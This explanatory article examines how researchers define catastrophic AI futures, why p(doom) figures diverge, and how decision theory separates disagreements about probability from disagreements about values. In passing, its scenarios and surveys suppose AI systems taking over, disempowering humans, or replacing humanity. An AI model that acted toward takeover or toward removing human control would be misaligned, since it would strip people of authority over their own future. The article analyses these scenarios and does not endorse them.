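# Disagreement among researchers over which AI futures would be catastrophic

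## What it means to call an AI future catastrophic

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI systems, or people using them, will kill a large part of humanity, take control of the world away from humanity, or spoil the long-run future in some other way. Computer scientists, philosophers and forecasters have argued for years about how large this risk is. Some put the chance that AI wipes out humanity above nine in ten, and others below one in ten thousand. They also disagree, less visibly, about which futures would be bad. If conscious AI systems replaced humanity and flourished for a million years, some researchers would call that the worst event in history and others a success, though they may well agree on how likely it is.

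A risk combines a probability with a badness. The mathematician Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, gives a simple instance: if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by AI by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation. The probability here is one in a thousand, the badness is the death of everyone now alive (a little over eight billion people), and multiplying them gives the size of the risk removed. Where several bad futures are possible, the products add up:

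risk = p₁ × b₁ + p₂ × b₂ + p₃ × b₃ + …

Each p is the probability of one future, and each b is its badness, or how much worse it is than some stated point of comparison, by the values of the person judging. Gowers's b is a headcount of people now alive, so readers with very different values can accept his sum. But the headcount leaves out the generations who would never be born and whatever might take humanity's place. Someone who cares about those things will want a different b, and observation can't show which b is right.

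Four imagined futures illustrate the difficulty. In *human-led flourishing*, humans thrive and stay in charge. In *benevolent AI rule*, humans live well but AI systems make the decisions. In *conscious AI successors*, humans are gone and AI systems with rich experiences thrive. In the *unconscious AI future*, humans are gone and the remaining AI systems experience nothing. Hardly anyone would call human-led flourishing a catastrophe. Whether the other three are catastrophes depends on the definition, and the definitions in use fall into two families.

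### Counting the dead

The simplest way to keep values out of the word "catastrophe" is to define it by a number of deaths. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the participants as experts on nuclear, biological and AI dangers and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, a researcher at the institute, explains that the two central questions were about catastrophe, defined as the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years, and extinction. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The extinction tournament*, a fall in the human population below 5,000 counted as extinction.

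Anyone could check these definitions against a census, so a person who would welcome AI successors and a person who would dread them will agree on whether the population has dropped below 5,000. But the definitions can give odd results. Astral Codex Ten points out that Genghis Khan's armies and the Black Death each killed about a fifth of humanity, but over decades, so it is unclear whether anything in recorded history would count as a catastrophe under the tournament's definition. The choice of 10%, five years, and humans rather than all creatures that can suffer also reflects a view about what matters, though people can apply the definitions without sharing that view.

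The estimated risk depends heavily on how bad an outcome must be to count. The median expert in the tournament gave a 20% chance of catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. For AI alone, the AI experts' medians were 12% for catastrophe and 3% for extinction. One newspaper could therefore report that experts see a 12% risk of AI disaster and another that they see a 3% risk, both citing the same thirty or so people.

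Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes a newer project, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, which covers more levels of harm. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist behind much of the research on superforecasting, is part of the project. Its AI forecasters estimate the chance that AI causes losses ranging from a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to 10% of the world's population. People would survive losses on this scale and could check whether the forecasts were right, which would be impossible after extinction. Harford reports that these forecasters put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050.

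The tournament's counts classify both conscious AI successors and the unconscious AI future as extinction, without distinguishing between them. Benevolent AI rule does not register at all if nobody died on the way there, even though humans have permanently lost control of their future. Counts work well for forecasting because they ignore everything except how many people live or die, but for the same reason they don't help in deciding which of these three futures to fear.

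### Definitions that need a standard of value

Philosophers who write about the long-run future have mostly wanted a definition of catastrophe that captures why extinction would matter. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves rejects the obvious definition of an existential catastrophe as the extinction of the human species. One of her reasons is that humanity will die out eventually whatever happens, so under this definition a catastrophe would be certain and only its date would be unknown.

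Nick Bostrom's 2013 definition avoids this problem by using the word "premature". As the 2025 review *Extinction of the human species* reports it, an existential risk threatens either to bring "Earth-originating intelligent life" to a premature end or to do "permanent and drastic" damage to its chances of "desirable future development". Whether damage is permanent is a matter of fact, though a hard one to foresee. To call an end premature, a reader needs a view about how long that life should have lasted, and to call damage drastic, a scale for measuring the loss. The definition depends most on "desirable", which nobody can apply without first deciding what is worth having.

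The phrase "Earth-originating intelligent life" also matters because it covers more than humans. It arguably includes a civilisation of AI systems that people built on Earth. If so, an event in which every human died but conscious AI successors survived would not be an extinction in Bostrom's sense, and whether it was catastrophic would depend on whether the successors' development was desirable. The same event could therefore be catastrophic by headcount but not by the value-based definition.

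Bostrom also sorted existential risks into four classes based on "technological maturity", roughly the stage at which a civilisation has nearly as much productive power and control over nature as it could ever get. In *human extinction*, humanity dies out before reaching that stage. In *permanent stagnation*, it survives but never gets there. In *flawed realisation*, it gets there, but in a form that is badly and irreparably defective. In *subsequent ruination*, it gets there with good prospects but later loses them permanently. Given an agreed idea of technological maturity, one could recognise extinction or stagnation without making a moral judgement, though not explain why either was bad. Recognising a flawed realisation does require a moral judgement, because calling a rich and technically accomplished civilisation "flawed" means saying what it lacks that matters.

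The unconscious AI future is close to a standard example of flawed realisation. Bostrom himself gave the example of unconscious machines replacing humans, which would leave great wealth and nobody to enjoy it. Benevolent AI rule is harder to classify. The forum post *Quick polls on AGI doom* notes that many longtermists, people who give great moral weight to the far future, regard disempowerment by AI as an existential catastrophe even when human welfare is rising fast. *Disempowerment* means that humans permanently lose control over their own future, whether or not they die. Such longtermists would say that the comfortable humans under AI rule have only a small fraction of what they could have had. Someone who cares mainly about how well actual people live might see little wrong with those humans' lives.

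Ord's shorter definition of an existential catastrophe is "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", as quoted from his 2020 book in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity?* In that book, *The precipice*, Ord (2020) distinguishes three ways of losing that potential: extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives in a terrible form "with little or no value". Calling a future a dystopia explicitly requires a standard of value. The word "potential" also implies one, since humanity has the potential for misery on a vast scale and Ord obviously means the potential for something good. *Existential catastrophe*, an encyclopedia-style entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, concludes that such a catastrophe could happen even if all humans survived indefinitely.

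Ord explains, in a passage that Convergence Analysis also quotes, that his focus on humanity is not meant to exclude the value of "successors to Homo sapiens". His definition therefore doesn't settle whether conscious AI successors would be a catastrophe. The reader has to decide whether such machines would carry humanity's potential forward or merely replace it.

Greaves adds a further complication by distinguishing the loss of potential from the loss of expected value, which is the average value of all possible futures, weighted by their probabilities. If an event cuts the chance of an excellent future from 60% to 5%, that future is still possible, so in one sense the potential is intact, but most of the expected value is gone. Whether a near-miss or a slow loss of control counts as a catastrophe can depend on which of the two a definition uses. Applying either definition requires first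 judging how good each future would be.

### P(doom)

Most people who follow the subject encounter p(doom) rather than any of these definitions. A person's p(doom) is their stated probability that AI leads to an outcome they count as doom. L'Express' *La probabilité que l'IA détruise l'humanité* traces the term to a Boston programmer who used it in 2009. It began as shorthand on internet forums and among AI researchers. Newspapers were writing about it by 2023, and in September 2026 it reached a much wider public.

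Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from the AI company Anthropic, accused the leading laboratories of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed him and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views within days, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Scribner (2026) reported in another Axios article, *Here's how AI could kill us all*, that questions about p(doom) were rising. The newsletter AI as Normal Technology complained in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay republished in 2026, that the term p(doom) was driving policy attention "to an unprecedented degree".

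The coverage gave "doom" no fixed meaning. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, equates it with human extinction. Tom's Guide's *How AI 'Could kill us all'* uses it to mean a catastrophe severe enough to threaten human survival, which humanity might still survive. Axios calls doom a "catch-all" and lists several well-known estimates together: Hubinger's 10% or more, 10% to 20% from the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, and 25% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Hubinger and Hinton were talking about extinction, while Amodei was talking about things going "really, really badly", which might include many outcomes that leave most people alive. His higher figure is therefore not evidence that he thinks extinction is more likely than Hubinger does.

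Besides the outcome, definitions of p(doom) can differ in time frame, conditions and cause. King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, lists readings in which AI kills everyone within ten years or within two hundred, and readings that give the chance of death if someone builds superintelligence or the chance overall. Retelling an estimate can also change its time frame. Shendruk quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade", from September 2026, and a few lines later restates it as a chance "by 2030". The essay *Against "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* separates causes. It gives a p(doom) of 2.6%, defined as misaligned AI killing or disempowering everyone, and adds about 8% for extinction or permanent disempowerment that AI brings about in other ways. A reader who counts both as "doom" would put the figure closer to 10%.

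Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, published a set of guesses from which his p(doom) could fairly be reported as 20%, 22% or 46%, depending on which outcomes count as doom. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* shows them in pictures. He gave 22% to an AI takeover. He gave 20% to most humans dying, made up of 11% because of a takeover and 9% for other reasons connected with AI, such as a more destructive war. He gave 46% to humanity having "irreversibly messed up our future" within ten years of building powerful AI, which is the sum of the 22%, the 9% and a further 15% for other failures, such as a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments.

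Many critics of p(doom) object instead that the probabilities are guesses. AI as Normal Technology argues that no validated method supports them, and Harford reports that Hinton told the BBC "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". They may be right, but even forecasters who knew the exact probability of every possible future would report different figures if they disagreed about which futures count as doom.

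### One forecast, three figures

In *Taboo P(doom)*, Barnard describes two people who state the same p(doom) but have different outcomes in mind. One is thinking of humans "being stripped for their atoms", the other of a slow loss of power in which nobody dies and everyone may live very well, but humanity misses almost all of the value it could have had. A commenter on the post also distinguishes between kinds of extinction, calling it a cosmic tragedy if dumb machines of no moral value replace humanity, but "maybe not so bad" if the machines are conscious and go on to spread a rich culture.

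Conversely, people can share a forecast and state different probabilities of doom. Suppose three forecasters all give 50% to human-led flourishing, 20% to benevolent AI rule, 15% to conscious AI successors and 15% to the unconscious AI future. They differ only in which of these futures they count as doom.

| Future | Shared forecast | Doom: humans no longer decide | Doom: humans are gone | Doom: nobody is left to experience anything |
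|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-led flourishing | 50% | – | – | – |
| Benevolent AI rule | 20% | 20% | – | – |
| Conscious AI successors | 15% | 15% | 15% | – |
| Unconscious AI future | 15% | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| **Reported p(doom)** | | **50%** | **30%** | **15%** |

The three forecasters already expect the same things, so no discovery about AI could make their figures agree. A journalist who collected their answers would wrongly conclude that one forecaster was more than three times as pessimistic as another.

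P(doom) is a crude measure because it is the risk formula with every badness set to one or zero. The forecaster who reports 50% may think the unconscious AI future is a thousand times worse than benevolent AI rule, but each adds its full probability to the total. Questionnaires can have the same problem, as when a survey of AI researchers combines extinction and severe disempowerment in a single question.

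Readers also can't tell from the figures what kind of disagreement lies behind them. The forecaster who reports 30% leaves benevolent AI rule out of her estimate. She may think it a good future, in which case she and the forecaster who reports 50% have an *evaluative disagreement* about how good or bad that future would be. Or she may find it appalling but use the word "doom" only for cases where people die. Then the disagreement is *definitional*, and it would disappear once they agreed on how to use the word. To find out which it is, someone would have to describe benevolent AI rule to her and ask how bad it would be.

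## How disagreements about values differ from disagreements about probabilities

The distinction between empirical and evaluative disagreement is much older than the debate about AI. In the 1940s, the American philosopher C. L. Stevenson distinguished *disagreement in belief* from *disagreement in attitude* in his essay "The Nature of Ethical Disagreement" and his book *Ethics and Language*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson*, two people disagree in belief when their beliefs can't both be true, as when one spouse thinks their anniversary is in June and the other thinks it is in July. They disagree in attitude when they want things that can't both happen. Two friends who want to have dinner together disagree in this way if one wants a restaurant with music and the other wants a quiet one, even though neither is mistaken about any restaurant.

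Stevenson thought that moral disputes almost always involve disagreement in both attitude and belief. When a union demands higher wages and the company refuses, the two sides disagree in attitude, but they may also disagree about how much the cost of living has risen or whether the company could pay more and still make a profit. Attitudes often rest on beliefs like these, so checking the accounts might end the dispute. But people can also agree on the facts and still disagree in attitude. In another of Stevenson's examples, a mother and son agree about the dangers of football, but he still wants to play and she still doesn't want him to. According to Oxford University Press's *Chapter 10 Chapter Summary*, a student's guide to the essay, Stevenson gave attitudes the larger role because they determine which facts are relevant to a dispute, and because the dispute ends only when the attitudes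 no longer conflict.

Disputes over AI succession contain the same mixture. One person may dread the replacement of humanity because she assumes that machines can't experience anything. If she became convinced that the successors would have rich experiences, she might stop dreading it and no longer disagree with a successionist. Another person may dread it equally whether or not the successors are conscious, so no discovery about machine consciousness would reduce his disagreement with the successionist.

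The risk formula from the previous section keeps the two ingredients apart. Decision theorists use a more general version that covers good futures as well as bad ones, the *expected utility* of an action:

expected utility = p(s₁) × u(s₁) + p(s₂) × u(s₂) + …

p(s) is again the probability of future s, and u(s) is its *utility*, a number for how good or bad that future is by the values of the person judging.

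Suppose a laboratory could launch an AI system, and the launch would lead either to humans staying in charge (H) or to AI systems replacing humanity (R). Ann and Bob both assign a utility of 0 to not launching, but they disagree about the probabilities and utilities of H and R.

| | P(R) | u(H) | u(R) | Expected utility of launching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.1 | 10 | −20 | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = +7 |
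| Bob | 0.9 | −20 | 10 | 0.1 × (−20) + 0.9 × 10 = +7 |

Ann wants humans in charge and thinks they very probably will be, while Bob wants AI successors to take over and thinks they very probably will. They therefore favour launching the AI system equally strongly.

### What could settle the disagreement

If the laboratory launches, the result will give Ann and Bob some evidence about their probabilities. Forecasters commonly measure their accuracy with the *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. For a yes-or-no event, it is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better. If R happens, Ann scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 and Bob scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01.

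One event proves little, since things with a probability of 0.1 do happen one time in ten. Over hundreds of forecasts, though, the average score will separate good forecasters from bad ones. The Brier score also rewards honesty. Someone who believes that an event has probability p, but reports q, can expect a score of

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

She can't change the last term. The first term reaches its minimum, zero, when she reports what she believes. Statisticians call a rule with this property a *proper scoring rule*.

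Nobody can score Ann's −20 in the same way, because R doesn't supply an observed quantity to subtract it from. After humanity has been replaced, any surviving record would be equally compatible with her −20 and Bob's +10, so they could agree on every detail of what happened and still disagree about how good or bad it was.

This contrast is not absolute, because some apparent value judgements depend on forecasts and many beliefs can't be scored. A person who assigns benevolent AI rule a very low utility because she expects to be miserable under it may turn out to be content, which would count against her forecast but not her values. Forecasts of extinction are among the beliefs that no scoring rule can test. If conscious AI successors are possible, whether a given machine is conscious is a question of fact, but there is no agreed test for scoring forecasts about it. A dispute about beliefs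 may therefore last as long in practice as a dispute about values. Forecasters can still build a record on smaller, nearer events, which gives some reason to trust or distrust them on the large one, but there is no comparable record for values.

### Whether discussion brings people together

Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people have the same priors, and their posteriors for some event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal. Their *priors* are the probabilities they held before seeing any evidence, and their *posteriors* are the probabilities they hold afterwards. A fact is *common knowledge* between them if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that, and so on without end. The theorem holds even if they have seen quite different evidence and haven't shown it to each other.

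Disagreements about probabilities can disappear when people share what they know. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin, 2015) illustrates this with a game. An urn contains many black balls and a few white ones, say one in ten. Two players each draw a ball, look at it in secret and put it back. They then estimate the probability that the total number of white balls drawn is even, meaning none or two. Suppose one player draws white and the other black. The player with the white ball reasons that the other probably drew black, making the total one, so she says 0.1. The player with the black ball says 0.9. When they hear each other's estimates, each can work out what the other drew. Both now know that exactly one ball was white, so they both change their estimate to 0, a figure neither had proposed.

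Real people rarely come close to meeting the conditions of Aumann's theorem. The players in the urn game start with the same prior because both know the proportions of the balls, but nobody has equivalent knowledge about the future of AI. *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* (2015) points out that Aumann's proof uses four assumptions that are missing from the usual statement of the theorem. They include that it is common knowledge between the two people what their shared prior is, that each of them revises it by the standard rule for taking in evidence, and that anyone who knows something knows that she knows it. In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) take the huge volume of trade in financial markets as a sign that people's beliefs can stay very different. They leave open whether the traders began with different priors or have merely seen different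 information without fully understanding each other's view of the world.

Aumann's theorem therefore implies that a lasting disagreement between AI forecasters about a probability needs an explanation, but it doesn't predict that they will converge. Perhaps they started from different priors, one of them doubts the other's reasoning, or they haven't fully understood each other.

This argument does not extend to utilities. In the urn game, each player's figure contains information about a ball that the other hasn't seen. When Bob tells Ann that he values R at +10, she learns something about Bob. She may also suspect that he knows something about R that she has missed, perhaps that the successors would be happy. She should then take his view seriously, but she would be learning from his beliefs. Once they agree about every fact concerning R, his +10 gives her no further reason to update, and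 she can keep her −20 without making a mistake in reasoning. In expected utility theory, evidence changes probabilities but not utilities. The theory has no shared starting point for utilities, and no rule by which evidence would bring two people's utilities closer together.

### What people's choices conceal

An outsider who watches how worried somebody is, or how much she would give up to prevent a disaster, sees only the product of probability and badness. Suppose that one official thinks AI has a 2% chance of replacing humanity and gives that outcome a badness of 100, while another thinks it has a 20% chance and gives it a badness of 10. Since

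0.02 × 100 = 0.20 × 10 = 2,

they will support the same safety budget. The difference shows only when something changes. If a study convinced both officials that the true chance was 2%, the first would be as concerned as before, while the second's concern would fall from 2 to 0.2.

Stevenson gave an everyday example of the same difficulty. A chess expert opens with a weak move against a novice. An onlooker can't tell whether the expert thinks the move is strong or is being kind, because either a belief or a desire could explain it. Watching several games might help if the onlooker could assume that either the expert's beliefs or his desires stayed the same.

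Economists have usually tried to infer people's beliefs from their bets. If somebody would rather receive £100 if it rains than £100 if it doesn't, she presumably thinks rain is more likely. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015) describes a case where this inference fails. An outsider who wants to know who will win a foreign election consults a local expert, who believes that a certain candidate will win. The expert also thinks his victory would be so disastrous for her country that she wouldn't care about any money she received afterwards. She therefore won't bet on him, and anyone who infers her beliefs from her bets will conclude that she expects him to lose. Economists call this the problem of *state-dependent utility*, because how much the prize is worth to her depends on which event occurs.

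The problem is worse than a few odd cases would suggest. Tsakas (2025), in *Belief identification by proxy*, sets out why even a complete record of somebody's choices between bets can't identify her beliefs. Suppose that she gives each future s the probability p(s), and that u(s, x) is the utility to her of receiving x in that future. Now imagine another person who has different probabilities q(s), none of them zero, and whose utilities in each future are hers multiplied by p(s)/q(s). Each term of the second person's expected utility is

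q(s) × [p(s)/q(s)] × u(s, x) = p(s) × u(s, x),

which is the same as the first person's. The two will make the same choice every time. Since q could be almost anything, infinitely many combinations of beliefs and values fit the same behaviour.

When economists infer probabilities from bets, they usually assume that a prize has the same utility in every future. Tsakas points out that hating a future does not affect this method, because it adds the same constant to the utility of every prize in that future and leaves the bets unchanged. The method gives distorted probabilities when a future changes the value of extra money, as futures with advanced AI very likely would. Suppose an investor thinks that benevolent AI rule has a 20% chance, and expects an extra pound to be worth only a tenth as much to her in that world because she would already have most of what she needs. When she considers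 a small bet, AI rule gets a weight of 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 and everything else gets 0.8. She therefore bets like someone who thinks the chance is 0.02/0.82, or about 2.4%. Her bets would reveal nothing about how likely she thinks human extinction is, because she would pay nothing for a ticket that pays out after everyone is dead, whatever probability she gave it.

The statistician Leonard Savage, whose axioms underlie most of this work, knew about the difficulty. According to Tsakas, he told Aumann in a letter that he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along". Tsakas proposes a way around it. Suppose a man is paralysed and his wife would value money more if he recovered, so her bets on his recovery don't reliably show what she believes. He then enters a drug trial in which he is equally likely to get the drug or a placebo. For any given state of his health, she doesn't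 care which he took, so her bets on which one it was are reliable. Say she would offer three to one that he had the drug if he recovers, and two to one that he had the placebo if he doesn't. Only one pair of beliefs fits both odds, a 60% chance of recovery with the drug and a 20% chance without it. The 20% is the chance she gave him before the trial.

The method depends on finding some other event in which she has no stake, and on her still wanting money in each of the futures, so it would fail for extinction. Baccelli argues that any complete solution must use hypothetical preferences as well as choices, but in a later paper, *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (2019), he rejects the common view that the problem can be solved only if the person can influence what happens.

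Researchers could also ask people directly for their probabilities and values. This would avoid the algebraic problem, but wishful thinking could still distort the answers. Tsakas cites research in which people overestimated the chances of political events that they liked. Ann and Bob fit this pattern, since each gives a 90% chance to the future that he or she prefers. If wishful thinking explains their probabilities, their disagreement in belief comes partly from a disagreement in attitude, the reverse of the dependence that Stevenson described in the wage dispute.

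### Agreement for opposite reasons

Suppose a government has to decide about the launch on behalf of Ann and Bob, who both want it. Under the *Pareto principle*, which is standard in welfare economics, society should prefer one option to another if all its members do, so it seems the government should approve the launch.

The government could also average their probabilities and their utilities separately. Their average probability for R is 0.5, and their average utility is −5 for both H and R. Launching then has an expected utility of 0.5 × (−5) + 0.5 × (−5) = −5, so the government should forbid it. This conclusion doesn't depend on whether Ann's units of utility are comparable to Bob's, because at a probability of 0.5 each of them would expect −5 using only his or her own utilities.

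The conflict is general. In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) considered procedures that meet four conditions: the group's beliefs depend only on the members' beliefs, its values depend only on their values, it adopts any belief that all members share, and it never chooses an option when every member prefers another. They proved that any such procedure must be dictatorial about beliefs, meaning that the group adopts the beliefs of one particular member. In this example, even adopting Ann's probabilities wouldn't get a launch approved. If the government averaged the values, it would still arrive at −5, so it would also have to give her values more than 17/24 of the weight.

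Economists who accept these theorems have to give something up, and Mongin thinks it should be the Pareto principle. He calls an agreement like Ann and Bob's *spurious unanimity*, in which people express the same preference for conflicting reasons. In his example, a poor country with old traditions of handicraft and farming could build a bridge to a rich, fast-changing neighbour. Some of its people want the bridge because they expect it to bring in many foreign goods and ideas, which will replace a way of life they consider backward. The others love that way of life, and want the bridge because they expect so little traffic that it will bring some convenience and change nothing else. An international organisation will pay for the bridge as soon as they agree. Mongin argues that it shouldn't treat their unanimity as a reason to build. To act on the people's behalf, it needs reasons, and the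 only ones available are the people's own, which conflict. He concludes only that their agreement doesn't settle whether to build, not that the organisation should refuse.

Mongin shows that in Savage's version of expected utility theory, two people will agree spuriously on infinitely many pairs of options if their probabilities differ at all and they rank some pair of outcomes in opposite orders.

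*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives the example of two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel to the death. Each values winning at 1, losing at −5 and not fighting at 0, so each must think his chance of winning is better than five in six. They can't both be right, and if they had similar beliefs, they would not agree to fight. Yet the ordinary Pareto principle implies that society should prefer the duel, because both men do.

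Their remedy is to restrict the principle so that society has to respect a unanimous judgement only when everyone agrees on the probabilities of the outcomes involved. They prove that a society meets this weaker condition exactly when its probabilities are a weighted combination of its members' probabilities and its utilities are a weighted combination of their utilities. This permits the separate averaging that Hylland and Zeckhauser's conditions had ruled out. Ann and Bob disagree about P(R), so their shared preference no longer binds the government, and it can act on its figure of −5.

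The 2013 paper by Gilboa and colleagues contains a test that requires no averaging. An option passes if there is a single probability that would lead every member of the group to favour it if they all shared it. If P(R) is p, launching is worth 10 − 30p to Ann, so she needs p to be at most 1/3. It is worth 30p − 20 to Bob, so he needs p to be at least 2/3. No shared probability makes the launch good for both, and any between 1/3 and 2/3 makes it bad for both. If Bob instead had Ann's values and put P(R) at 0.3, he would expect +1 from the launch. The two would still disagree about the probability, but their agreement to launch would be genuine because any shared figure up to 1/3 would justify it to both.

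The reasoning behind the test distinguishes differences in taste from differences in belief because, in the abstract's words, "tastes cannot be wrong". If one person prefers apples and another prefers bananas, both gain by swapping, and no one has grounds for complaint. If two people bet on the price of oil because one thinks a rise is likely and the other thinks it unlikely, each expects to gain, but their beliefs can't both be correct.

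Ann and Bob would stop agreeing if the factual question were answered. If a discovery persuaded them both that P(R) was 0.1, Ann would still expect +7 from launching, while Bob would expect −17 and start campaigning against it. Agreement on the facts would therefore divide them, whereas it might have brought the two sides of the wage dispute together. A coalition for or against an AI policy may be vulnerable to the same kind of split if its members want different futures, and nobody could tell this from the policy's popularity.

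Averaging can also go wrong, because people sometimes share a probability by accident. Suppose that both players in the urn game draw white balls. Each puts the chance of an even total at 0.1, so a rule that respects shared probabilities would adopt 0.1. But anyone who hears both answers can work out that there are two white balls, so the total is certainly even. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) similarly objects that the restricted Pareto principle can commit society to a unanimous preference that everyone would abandon after pooling what they privately know.

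When a group averages its members' probabilities, the result also depends on whether it averages before or after it receives new evidence. Suppose one forecaster gives replacement a probability of 0.1 and another gives it 0.5. They then receive evidence that is three times as likely if replacement is coming as if it isn't. By Bayes's rule they should move to 0.25 and 0.75, which average to 0.5. If they had averaged first, they would have moved from 0.3 to about 0.56. In *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, Dietrich (2021) avoids this problem by combining values with a weighted average and beliefs with a geometric one, which multiplies the members' probabilities for each outcome, takes a root and rescales the results to add up to one. In the example, this gives 0.25 before the evidence and 0.5 after it, in either order. Values don't need a geometric average because, in this theory, evidence never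 changes them.

### If value disputes have right answers

Many philosophers would object to treating utilities as facts about the people who hold them, as all four contrasts so far do. *Moral realists* hold that some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks of them, so if Ann calls the replacement of humanity terrible and Bob calls it splendid, at least one of them is mistaken. *Anti-realists* deny that there is any fact of this kind for Ann or Bob to be mistaken about.

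Stevenson belonged to the second group. He was an emotivist, who thought that moral language serves largely to express attitudes and influence other people's, much like "Hooray!" or "Be kind". In *Ethics and Language* (1944), he concluded that reasoning may be unable to resolve some ethical disputes. Yale denied him tenure, apparently because this conclusion was unwelcome. He still saw a point in reasoning about values, since people's attitudes often change with their beliefs about the facts. But he thought that two people who agree about all the facts they consider relevant might still have different attitudes.

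Views like Stevenson's, on which moral judgements are more like desires than like beliefs, face a well-known difficulty. In *A Normative Theory of Disagreement*, Bex-Priestley and Shemmer ask why, if such views are right, people think that they disagree at all. One person's liking for tea doesn't contradict another's liking for coffee. Stevenson's answer was that people disagree when they want things that can't both happen. Ann and Bob do, since AI systems either will replace humanity or won't. That seems right about them, because they have a decision to make. It is less satisfying when one person condemns and another praises the same event in the distant past, since nothing is left to decide. Realists will say that these two people plainly disagree about whether the event was wrong.

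For a realist, then, value disputes are a kind of disagreement in belief, and they have right answers, but realism doesn't provide an event that would reveal them. If "good" meant "promotes human survival", a census could settle whether the replacement of humanity was bad. But Bob would reply that survival isn't what makes a future good, and a census couldn't settle that. Stevenson similarly complained that such definitions restrict in advance which facts may count. Other realists, following the philosopher G. E. Moore, hold that goodness is a property of its own kind, which no scientific description captures. On their view, Ann could be as wrong about R as about the boiling point of water, but her Brier score wouldn't reflect the error.

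Realism makes more difference to what Ann should do when she meets Bob. If "replacement would be bad" is true or false, she can give it a probability, and Bob's opinion may be evidence about it, just as the other player's figure was evidence about the balls. Aumann's theorem would then apply to them if they began with the same moral priors, which is a lot to assume about people brought up in different traditions. The assumption that tastes can't be wrong would also no longer apply to their disagreement over R. An anti-realist can give Ann reasons to compromise with Bob, such as fairness or the need to live together, but no reason to think she is wrong about the value of R merely because Bob feels differently.

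## Surveys and experiments that ask how good or bad a future would be

If researchers can't learn what people value from bets and votes, they can describe a future, tell people to assume it happens, and ask how good or bad it would be. They can leave out likelihood or ask about it separately. Few studies have applied this method to AI, and most respondents were members of the public. But their answers show that small changes in what people assume about a future can greatly change how good or bad they think it would be.

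### Choosing among twelve futures

The physicist Max Tegmark described twelve possible outcomes of advanced AI in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank he helped to found, put them into a web survey where anyone could pick a favourite. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises all twelve, six of which are especially open to dispute.

| Scenario | What happens | Who decides |
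|---|---|---|
| Benevolent dictator | An AI openly runs society and enforces strict rules, and most people approve | AI |
| Protector god | A nearly all-powerful AI makes people happy while hiding so well that they still feel in control | AI |
| Enslaved god | Humans confine a superintelligent AI and use it to produce enormous wealth and new technology, for good or ill | Humans |
| Zookeeper | An all-powerful AI keeps some humans, who feel like zoo animals and lament their fate | AI |
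| Descendants | AI systems replace humans but give them a graceful exit, so that people regard them as worthy heirs | AI |
| Reversion | People prevent superintelligence by returning to a pre-technological life, like the Amish | Humans |

The other six include a society without property in which humans and machines live together peacefully, and a conquest in which AI gets rid of humanity.

Tegmark (2017), in *Superintelligence survey*, published the answers of the first 14,866 respondents. Besides choosing a scenario, they said whether they wanted superintelligence at all, who should be in control if it arrived, and whether they would want an AI helper to be conscious or "like a zombie which can at best pretend to be conscious". The institute charted the results and updated the charts as more people answered.

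Those shares don't show how popular each future is, because the respondents selected themselves. Suppose 10% of all adults would choose Descendants, and these adults are five times as likely as everyone else to come across the survey and finish it. They would then supply 0.5/(0.5 + 0.9), or about 36%, of the answers. That figure would be 26 points too high, even though the usual margin of error with nearly 15,000 respondents would be under one percentage point. A self-selected sample is more useful for showing that a view exists. A few hundred sincere votes for Descendants would be enough to prove that some people prefer the replacement of humanity to eleven alternatives, including several in which humans do well.

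Even with a perfect sample, the votes would not show how people rank the scenarios they didn't choose. Two people who both chose the society without property might rank Descendants second and last. Some descriptions also include a judgment of the outcome. The humans in Descendants are proud of their replacements, so a vote for it might mean that replacement is fine in itself, or only that it is fine if people accept it. To judge the enslaved god scenario, respondents have to predict how the AI's owners would behave. And anyone who preferred reversion would be choosing a future that Bostrom would class, if it lasted, as permanent stagnation, one of his four kinds of existential catastrophe.

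For disputes over AI succession, the most serious gap is that Conn's summary of Descendants doesn't specify whether the machines experience anything. Respondents may have pictured conscious AI successors or unconscious ones. Their answers about an AI helper don't settle which, since a person might well want conscious heirs but an unconscious servant, to be sure that it doesn't suffer.

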